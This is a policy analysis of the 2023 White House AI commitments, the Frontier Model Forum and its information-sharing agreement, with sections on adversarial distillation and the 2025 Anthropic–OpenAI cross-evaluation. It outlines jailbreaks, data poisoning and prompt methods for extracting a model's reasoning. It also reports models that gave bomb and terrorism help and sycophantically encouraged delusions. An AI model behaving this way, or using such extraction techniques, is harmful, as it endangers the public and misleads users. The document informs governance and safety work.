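# Sharing information on AI risks among companies and governments under the 2023 White House commitments

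## What did the companies promise in July 2023?

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced that seven American companies had made eight voluntary commitments about the safety of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were established technology giants; OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection were younger firms whose main business was AI itself. The second of the eight commitments, the pledge for short, concerns information sharing. In it the companies undertook to work toward exchanging information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies signed a slightly different version in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the signatories to sixteen, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good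 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* gives the full text in a few pages and groups the commitments under three headings. "Safety" covers testing models before release and the pledge to share information on risks. "Security" covers protecting model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments under "Trust" cover marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. No law required any of this. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

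A developer knows things about its model that nobody outside the company can see. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that sharing up-to-date information about capabilities helps developers and researchers improve their safety tests and helps governments respond to new risks. Regulators without this information may regulate too much or too little.

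### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes a purely relative definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones in existence, from one that also requires the model to be potentially dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in the same month as the commitments, uses the second kind and reserves the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in July 2023 but, under either definition, stopped being one as stronger models came out.

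A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from being misused or from acting outside its permitted scope. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests and run filters that check their inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards. A user might, for example, hide a request for a dangerous recipe inside a story.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. The first commitment commits the companies to such tests, with some help from independent experts. The areas to be tested include help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. Red teams learn which jailbreaks work and what a model can do once jailbroken, so their tests are one of the main sources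 of the knowledge covered by the information-sharing pledge.

### The text of the pledge

The heading of the pledge begins "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments". The other seven headings open with more direct verbs, such as "Commit to", "Invest in" and "Publicly report". A company that has begun talks with its rivals about sharing information can fairly claim to be working toward it, even if they have not yet shared any.

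The heading covers three subjects. "Trust and safety risks" uses the technology industry's name for work against abuse of its services, such as fraud, harassment and the exploitation of children. "Dangerous or emergent capabilities" are a model's abilities that could cause serious harm or that appeared without the developer having planned them. "Attempts to circumvent safeguards" are made by attackers, most obviously through jailbreaks. A company reveals little about its own plans when it reports an attacker's technique, but a report on an emergent capability may describe a product that it has not yet released.

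In the first of the four sentences under the heading, the companies only recognise that information sharing, common standards and best practices are important. In the second, which contains the pledge's only firm duty, they "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards and best practices in frontier AI safety. The White House gives as an example the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had issued in January 2023. Such a framework sets out how an organisation should manage risk in general and contains no information about particular models or attacks. A company could therefore meet the duty in full by helping to write standards, without sharing any of its own findings.

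Findings come up only in the third sentence, where the verb changes to "can". The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on "advances in frontier capabilities" and on emerging risks and threats, and it can help set up technical working groups, but this wording obliges nobody to do either. The subject is also wider than before, since an advance in capabilities may be a commercial success that poses no danger. In the final sentence, the companies say they will "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". Engagement may mean handing over test results or just attending a meeting, and the companies decide what is appropriate.

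Lawyers and policy researchers who summarised the pledge in 2023 described it differently. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, described an agreement to share standards and best practices. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said the companies would work to improve information sharing by setting up a mechanism for shared standards. Ee and O'Brien gave the broadest reading in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They wrote that the companies had promised to share both best practices and findings on how malicious users could circumvent safeguards.

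### The fact sheet of the same day

The fact sheet that the administration also issued on 21 July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), helps explain Ee and O'Brien's reading. In it, the companies "commit to sharing information" about how to manage the risks of AI with the rest of the industry, governments, academic researchers and civil society. The next sentence lists best practices for safety, information on attempts to circumvent safeguards, and technical collaboration. The American National Standards Institute repeated the first of these sentences in its own notice that day, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), so the firmer wording also circulated beyond the White House.

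The table sets out what a company would have to do under each wording.

| Point | Full text of the pledge | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | Work toward sharing; no exchange has to result | Share information on managing AI risks |
| A joint body | Establish or join one for standards and best practices | No such duty |
| Governments | Work toward sharing; engage closely, as appropriate | Share information on managing AI risks |
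| Civil society and academia | Engage closely, as appropriate | Share information on managing AI risks |
| Attempts to circumvent safeguards | Work toward sharing | Share information |
| Dangerous or emergent capabilities | Work toward sharing | No mention in the sharing item |

The fact sheet is stronger than the full text in most rows. The difference is greatest for researchers and civil society groups, who would receive information under the fact sheet but only engagement under the full text. The fact sheet is weaker in the last row because its item on sharing omits dangerous capabilities, arguably the most important of the three subjects, although a broad reading of "managing AI risks" could include them.

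The full text is better evidence of what the companies promised than the fact sheet, which is the administration's summary of it for the public. OpenAI reprinted the full text on its website as *Moving AI governance forward*, kept the words "work toward", and introduced it as the commitments that OpenAI and other laboratories were making. Someone who read only the summary would reasonably have expected more than the companies had put in writing.

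### What the wording leaves out

The pledge sets no deadline for forming or joining a forum, or for a first exchange of information, although the White House wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately". The pledge also doesn't tie sharing to any stage in a model's life, such as the end of training or the weeks before release. Pistillo and Stix make a similar criticism of the White House commitments, finding no explanation of which "dangerous capabilities" companies should report, or when. They mainly criticise the sixth commitment, on public reports, which, unlike this pledge, at least ties reporting to the release of a new model.

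The commitment is equally vague about the recipients. "Companies" might mean the seven that signed, every developer of frontier models, or the many smaller firms that build products on other companies' models. "Governments" includes the US government, but with no indication of which agency should receive the information.

The pledge sets no minimum content either, and this has already led to a dispute. Meta claimed to have met the pledge by publishing material about the capabilities and limitations of its models. Wang and colleagues, who assessed the companies' public record against the commitments, rejected that claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Their interpretation is the more natural one, since the sixth commitment already covers publication and the pledge would otherwise add little to it, but it is still an interpretation. To make the pledge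 testable, they had to divide it into four yes-or-no questions: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with government, whether it belongs to a forum, and whether that forum passes on information about risks. For the last question, they added the condition that the forum must restrict who may join and what members may do with the information. Two members of the team separately scored each company on all eight commitments and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

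Fourth, the pledge does not call for any record of what the companies have shared. Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth commitment promises public reporting, so a company may be sharing information confidentially, as it pledged, without leaving any public evidence.

Finally, the commitments carry no penalty. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, published by the Associated Press that day, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They quoted James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, as saying that many technology companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges. Davis Wright Tremaine saw one possible route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section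 5 of its founding statute and has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as such a practice. The pledge's loose wording would make that route hard to use, because the FTC would first have to show what the company had promised, and it is hard to prove that a company did not "work toward" something.

The loose wording can be defended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. The natural recipient also did not exist yet, since four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, five days after the announcement. It would have been difficult in July 2023 to specify who should tell whom about what. That difficulty explains the lack of named recipients and minimum content better than it explains the lack of a record. Wang and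 colleagues suggest that signatories could publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they had done under each. Requiring such a report would have shown whether the companies had acted while leaving them free to choose their methods.

### Scope and duration

The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments covered no model then on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

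That conclusion probably goes too far for the pledge, because the clause applies only where a commitment mentions particular models, and the pledge mentions none. Five of the other commitments (those on red-teaming, model weights, reporting flaws, marking AI-generated content and public reports) contain the words "in scope" or "within scope", but the pledge does not. Its plain wording therefore already covered a jailbreak that worked against GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. A company could argue that the pledge concerns only the most advanced systems because it uses the terms "frontier AI safety" and "frontier capabilities". That argument has some force for the forum and its standards, but less for the heading, where "trust and safety risks" and "attempts to circumvent safeguards" have no such limit.

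The companies that joined in September 2023 signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Where a commitment in this text mentions particular models, it covers those more powerful than the company's own best model to date. This change matters little for the pledge, for the reason just given. The revised text also lets the forum facilitate sharing only "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies must obey privacy laws and regulations anyway, but they write their own contracts, so the mention of contractual obligations matters more. A later signatory that has agreed with a customer to keep an incident confidential can cite the commitments as a reason not to share it, which the original seven cannot do.

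Both versions contain the same sentence on duration. The companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until "regulations covering substantially the same ...". The sentence does not specify which country's regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues are substantially the same.

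## How did the Frontier Model Forum come to carry the pledge?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signatories to the White House commitments, launched the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) on 26 July 2023. They published their joint announcement as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) and an Anthropic press release (2023). In it, they credit the US government, among others, with important work on AI safety and present the Forum as a way to build on that work, but they don't mention the commitments.

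The wording of the announcement nevertheless follows the commitments closely. The pledge's heading includes the phrase "information sharing among companies and governments", and the founders used exactly those words for one of the Forum's three areas of work. Their objectives include sharing knowledge about "trust and safety risks", another phrase from the pledge, and supporting the use of AI against climate change and cancer, as in the eighth commitment. The Forum also launched only five days after the commitments, so the companies had probably planned it while they were discussing the commitments with the administration. They very likely designed the Forum with the pledge in mind, although they presented it as their own initiative.

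The Forum still describes its origins as its founders did. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 traces its work on information sharing to a founding mandate and quotes the launch announcement, again without mentioning the White House. The Forum is therefore accountable for carrying out the mandate to the same companies that wrote it.

That mandate is firmer than the pledge in one respect. Under the pledge, a forum "can facilitate" sharing, whereas the founders wrote that theirs would "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing and focus on this in the coming year. They named "relevant stakeholders" as participants alongside companies and governments. They also promised to follow the cybersecurity practice of responsible disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing it. But the mandate is vaguer about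 what information should be shared. It covers "AI safety and risks" and does not mention dangerous capabilities or attempts to circumvent safeguards. The voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 (the 2025 agreement) includes both again.

### Legal form, control and money

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations. Unlike a charity, such a body exists to advance the common interests of its members. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the organisation gives itself three mandates:

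- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
- to advance the science of the field;
- to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry.

Chris Meserole has led the Forum as executive director since the founders announced his appointment in October 2023. An operating board oversees the organisation, and member companies hold every seat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists six board members, including Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

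The founders had also planned to take advice from outsiders, announcing in July 2023 that an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds would help guide the Forum's strategy. In September 2024 the Forum's web page *Our mission* still promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. Two years later the page no longer mentioned one.

Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is little compared with its members' resources. In 2025 it also took over management of the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, from the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that was winding down. The Forum's four founders and four philanthropic donors had started the fund with more than $10 million, according to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024). The fund has awarded more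 than $9 million in two rounds, but its grants do not oblige any company to disclose what it knows about its own models.

### Members and signatories

At the launch, the founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute. They defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that definition excludes every existing model. The Forum has since adopted a more workable definition: a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer somewhat behind the leaders can therefore qualify, and the Forum says it chose the wider definition to bring in more participants.

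The other conditions are more demanding. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must:

- prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release;
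- support outside evaluations and research;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, ten months after they signed the pledge. When it admitted them, the Forum explained that they had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building toward them, and that they had a record of including safety measures in development. No other company had joined by 4 June 2026, when Meserole named the same six members to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The table compares that list with the signatories of the White House commitments.

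| Signatories | Signed the commitments | Member of the Forum in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes, as founders (July 2023) |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes, since May 2024 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No |

So ten of the sixteen signatories are outside the Forum. The pledge lets a company join or establish any suitable forum or mechanism, so being outside this one does not by itself break it. Some signatories probably could not join, since firms such as Palantir and Scale AI do not mainly develop frontier models.

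Elon Musk's xAI is a more awkward omission from the Forum's June list. Musk launched the company in the same month that the Forum was launched, and it did not sign the 2023 commitments. SpaceX has since folded xAI into its AI unit, SpaceXAI. In September 2026, xAI signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety at the White House, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two of the six are not on the Forum's list. Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, attended the meeting but did not sign.

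SpaceX has had poor relations with at least one Forum member, OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to a coding-tool company that SpaceX owns, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the two sides later agreed on a new contract with stronger protections. The dispute would make a confidential exchange of safety findings harder to arrange now, but it came too late to explain why xAI had stayed outside the Forum since 2023.

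The Forum has no Chinese member either. In his testimony, Meserole mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek only as a source of risk. He noted that attackers had used its models and that others had accused it of adversarial distillation, which is training a competing model on another company's outputs against that company's terms.

### The twenty months before the 2025 agreement

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, twenty months after its launch. The founders had named information sharing as a focus for the first year, so the work took longer than they had suggested.

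The Forum's explanation covers only part of that time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum had spent "the past year" working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies would share and to set up the necessary legal protections. This puts the start of the detailed work in about the spring of 2024, eight months after the launch.

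The dates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* show what it was doing before then. It had no executive director for its first three months. In February 2024 it joined a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up, and on 1 April it announced the AI Safety Fund's first round of grants. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May, shortly after the legal work must have begun, so the agreement then had to suit six companies instead of four. In August the Forum reported on its early progress, including several new AI safety programmes and participation in that year's AI summit in Seoul.

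The Forum began publishing guidance on best practices long before it announced the agreement. Its first issue brief, on red-teaming, came out in October 2023, and it had published ten by the time of the announcement. This order fits the pledge, whose only firm duty concerns standards and best practices. Guidance is also easier to produce because it does not have to reveal what a company's own tests found.

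The companies shared some information in the meantime. The Forum says it tried out briefings on work its members were publishing, such as jailbreaks found by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on malicious users, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. The briefings may have led to faster fixes. But they drew on material the companies had chosen to publish, and the harder legal questions concern findings a company wants to keep confidential.

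The twenty-month delay was long for a field where developers release new models every few months. The Forum was not idle in that time, and lawyers had real questions to settle before competitors could exchange secrets. But the Forum has not explained why detailed work on its third mandate began only in 2024, although its founders had described that mandate in July 2023. Its small budget and the months without a director are plausible reasons.

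### Is an industry body a suitable vehicle?

Journalists raised doubts on the day of the launch. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum in its headline as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby", and in the article as a trade organisation that aimed to craft new regulations. A writer for Futurism objected that the government could not enforce the Forum's rules through fines or other sanctions, and called the body "mostly symbolic", at least for the time being. The writer also noted that Meta and Musk's new company were missing.

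The prediction about lobbying has not formally come true. The Forum says that it does not lobby, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies. But he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and the Forum runs one of the existing channels. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. The Forum's members would benefit from these recommendations, though they may not legally count as lobbying.

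The criticism about enforcement has held up better. The 2025 agreement is voluntary, so no public authority can penalise a member for sharing nothing under it. The companies also control the Forum's board and budget, so no outsider on the board could object if they decided to share less. A government agency or an independent body would not have the same conflict of interest, although companies might tell it less.

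Closed membership creates a separate problem, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's, and the competitor's users stay exposed if only the Forum's six members hear about it. Smaller developers also resent rules written by the largest ones. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined the positions on regulation of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all Forum members. It found pushback from governments, advocates and competitors, including Cohere, a signatory outside the Forum. That dispute is about public regulation, not the Forum, but it shows why an outsider might distrust standards that these five companies agree on among themselves.

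In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum describes the exchange among its six members as a pilot and a first step, and gives practical reasons for starting small. It argues that these companies are at the frontier of AI development and do the most to build technical solutions to the risks in question. Information sharing also depends heavily on trust, and companies withhold information if they fear that disclosing it will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A narrow exchange puts the specialists who work on a particular danger in direct contact and avoids the problem that a broad one can give participants too many reports of little value.

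These are good reasons for a small pilot. Six companies needed about a year to agree on scope and legal protections, and sixteen would probably have needed longer. These reasons are weaker grounds for keeping the membership at six more than two years after Amazon and Meta joined, particularly now that xAI and Nvidia make safety promises at the White House alongside the Forum's members. The need for trust among engineers also doesn't explain the missing advisory board, whose members could have guided the Forum's strategy without seeing any jailbreaks.

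The Forum says it intends to try sharing information with other frontier companies. Three of its four founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to create a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

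## What do the Forum's members share with one another?

The 2025 agreement lets the Forum's six members exchange information about the most serious risks of frontier models and limits what recipients may do with that information. Meserole told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that all six are parties to the agreement. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership. The Forum has not published the text, but it described the main terms in its March 2025 announcement, a February 2026 progress update and a May 2026 issue brief.

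### Three categories of information

Members may share only information that relates to one of three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief. The table lists each category with the Forum's own examples and the subject of the closest pledge.

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples | Closest subject of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning | Attempts to circumvent safeguards |
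| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators | Attempts to circumvent safeguards, and a small part of trust and safety risks |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy | Dangerous or emergent capabilities |

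Several of these terms come from computer security. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. An attack vector is the route an attacker takes into a system, and a cyber-threat indicator is a sign of an attack, such as a suspicious internet address. A vulnerability is a flaw in the model, while a threat is a person or method that might exploit it. If a criminal group used a jailbreak to get help with malware, the wording of the jailbreak would count as vulnerability information and the details of the group's accounts as threat information.

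The agreement covers attempts to circumvent safeguards and dangerous capabilities well, but it covers an emergent capability only if that capability could cause large-scale harm. It would not cover, for example, a model's unexpected ability to translate a rare language.

Trust and safety risks fit the 2025 agreement least well, because most fraud and harassment involve neither an attack on a model nor a capability that threatens society as a whole. The Forum chose this narrow scope to address risks that existing channels for more general AI problems handle badly. As a result, sharing information under the agreement alone cannot fulfill the whole pledge.

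### Nine permitted uses

A recipient may use what it learns only for purposes on a fixed list. The Forum's brief names nine:

- threat detection, including profiles of attackers;
- safe development of models, for example by generating artificial training data that closes known safety gaps;
- incident response, by preparing countermeasures to particular threats in advance;
- model evaluations, such as automated tests and red-teaming exercises;
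- safeguards against known methods of attack;
- safety research, including work that makes independent evaluations possible;
- safety guidance, meaning internal policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for abnormal behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse;
- vulnerability assessments of the recipient's own systems.

Nearly every entry carries a restriction such as "for safety and security purposes only". These restrictions protect competition, because rivals can break antitrust law if they exchange facts that help them align their prices, output or release plans. A safety report on an unreleased model, for instance, might accidentally reveal the planned launch date. Planning a launch is not on the list, so a recipient that moved its own release in response would be breaking the agreement.

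The same restrictions protect companies' secrets. A company that sends a rival its test questions gives away specialist work and shows what its safety team considers dangerous. It will share the questions more readily if the rival has promised not to use them to build a product.

The agreement depends on good faith, because an engineer who has read a competitor's findings will still know them when she returns to product work. The Forum doesn't explain in its three public accounts of the agreement how a member would discover that another had misused its information, or what would happen then.

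### An illustrative example

Suppose developer A has written 400 dual-use questions about viruses and bacteria, meaning questions that both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask. A's newest model answers 60 of them in enough detail to help an attacker. A sends the questions and its results to developer B, another member of the Forum.

The results fall under capabilities of concern, because they show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If A had also found a wording that makes its model answer questions it normally refuses, that wording would be a jailbreak, which falls under vulnerabilities.

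B may ask its own model the 400 questions and count the dangerous answers, which is a model evaluation. It may tune the filter that checks its model's answers, which counts as work on safeguards. It may also generate similar questions and train its model to respond to them safely.

But B may not use the questions to make its model a better biology assistant for pharmaceutical companies. It may not quote A's results in its sales material or release a model earlier because the results suggest that A's model will be late. B also may not share the questions with a developer outside the Forum, since the exchange is open only to members.

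The case is harder if the tuned filter also blocks fewer harmless requests from biologists, because this both improves the filter and makes the product more attractive to paying customers. The nine uses clearly permit B to improve the filter with A's questions, but they leave open how far B may use those questions to make the product more attractive.

### What the members exchanged in the first year

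By February 2026 the members had shared information of all three kinds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum mentions security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A rival's engineers can run a whole repository of jailbreaks against a new model before release and repair the safeguards that fail.

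The Forum also used the agreement to develop materials on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including datasets for evaluating models and documents on emerging practices for model outputs. The illustrative case above is therefore close to work the Forum says it has done. In its May brief, the Forum also said that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

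Outsiders cannot check much of this. Without the agreement's text, they cannot tell whether it requires members to share information or only allows them to. The Forum has not published how much members share, so the "repository" might contain a dozen jailbreaks or many thousands. Nor has it disclosed how quickly members share what they find, although reporting a jailbreak to a rival within a day can prevent far more misuse than reporting it after six months. One company might have supplied most of the material. The Forum's claim about improvements is equally hard to test because the Forum does not name any model or safeguard that a member changed.

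Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing a jailbreak repository would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of items in each category, the typical delay and the number of contributing members without exposing any technique.

The Forum has been more open about how to judge a jailbreak's severity. In November 2026 it released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The ratings reflect the capabilities an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026). Ferreira's headline compares the system to CVSS, the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published a draft framework it had worked on with the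 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyberdefenders access to advanced AI.

A common severity scale could make the private exchange more useful by helping recipients decide which jailbreaks to deal with first.

### The exchange on adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation is the best-documented subject of exchange through the Forum. The copier sends a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how this works in practice. Copiers especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate steps in which a model reasons toward its answer. Developers usually hide most of it from users, so copiers try to extract it indirectly. They may:

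- tell the model to write out its reasoning on hard scientific problems;
- submit draft reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it;
- have the model grade other answers and explain its grading in detail.

Another method needs no reasoning text. The copier trains a separate program to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, then adjusts the student until the program can no longer tell them apart.

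Copying is difficult to detect because all these methods have innocent uses. Students revising for exams also ask for worked solutions, and many companies pay for automated grading, so the content of a single request is weak evidence of copying.

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying, especially by Chinese competitors. It attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, both in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) and in the longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and Bloomberg did not report whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were also involved.

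Some later accounts were more definite than this evidence supports. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the exchange as a plan the three firms had announced. The Bloomberg story mentions no such announcement.

The companies had been complaining about distillation for more than a year. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models, using increasingly sophisticated methods. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model's capabilities. Google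 also reported an increase in attempts to extract its models.

The Forum's descriptions of the three categories do not mention distillation. It fits best under threats, which include unauthorised access and the people behind it. The permitted uses for threat detection and monitoring would cover responses to distillation.

The companies' disclosures suggest that the volume of requests helps most with detection. They say they can measure the prevalence of attacks by the number of large-scale data requests. Pooling information could strengthen this signal, because an operator can spread its requests over several companies and many accounts, so that each company sees only moderate use. If the companies compared internet addresses, payment details or repeated wording, they might recognise one operator behind accounts that looked harmless separately. Bloomberg did not report which of these details,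 if any, the companies exchange. Its sources said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, and Meserole asked Congress for clarity on distillation in particular.

Critics can object that the exchange protects revenue as much as safety. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described it as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against rivals that were eroding their pricing power. It noted that firms such as Pinterest and Airbnb had experimented with Chinese-built models, citing lower costs and competitive performance. Bloomberg's reporting supports the objection. One of its anonymous sources said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year.

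The companies and the Forum answer that a student model can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This argument is strongest for dangerous skills. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Forum warns that a copied model may keep strong coding abilities but have learned little of the original's safety training, which would make it useful for cyberattacks. If the copied model's developer releases it openly, anyone can run it without supervision. The argument is much weaker for a student that only writes advertising copy more cheaply, although the teacher's developer may lose just as much revenue to it. The size of the safety problem is also uncertain, because the three companies have not shown how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models.

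The members probably have both motives, and the same data serves both. The exchange shows that rivals can cooperate through the Forum when they lose money to the same outsiders. It is weaker evidence that a company will share findings that hurt only itself, such as an embarrassing flaw in its own model, because it gains far less by telling its competitors.

### Sharing between pairs of companies

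Some companies cooperate directly with one another. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told journalists that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details. Much more is known about an earlier project, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results on 27 August 2025.

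Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both included their own models for comparison. The testers used the companies' ordinary developer interfaces, but each company relaxed some of its external filters so that they would not block the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products that the public used. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

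Anthropic looked mainly for harmful tendencies. A version of Claude played users and invented difficult situations, and another Claude model scored the responses, usually without being told which model had produced them. The main misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic's team found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", meaning none showed an extreme tendency to act against its developers' intentions. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests and gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models at first questioned a simulated user's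 delusions but later encouraged them.

OpenAI (2025) concentrated on four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions:** The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On one test of keeping a password secret, both had perfect scores, as did o3.
- **Jailbreaks:** Claude resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini overall, although it performed about as well as o3 in one scenario after OpenAI corrected for errors in the automatic grading.
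- **False statements:** On difficult factual questions the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up.
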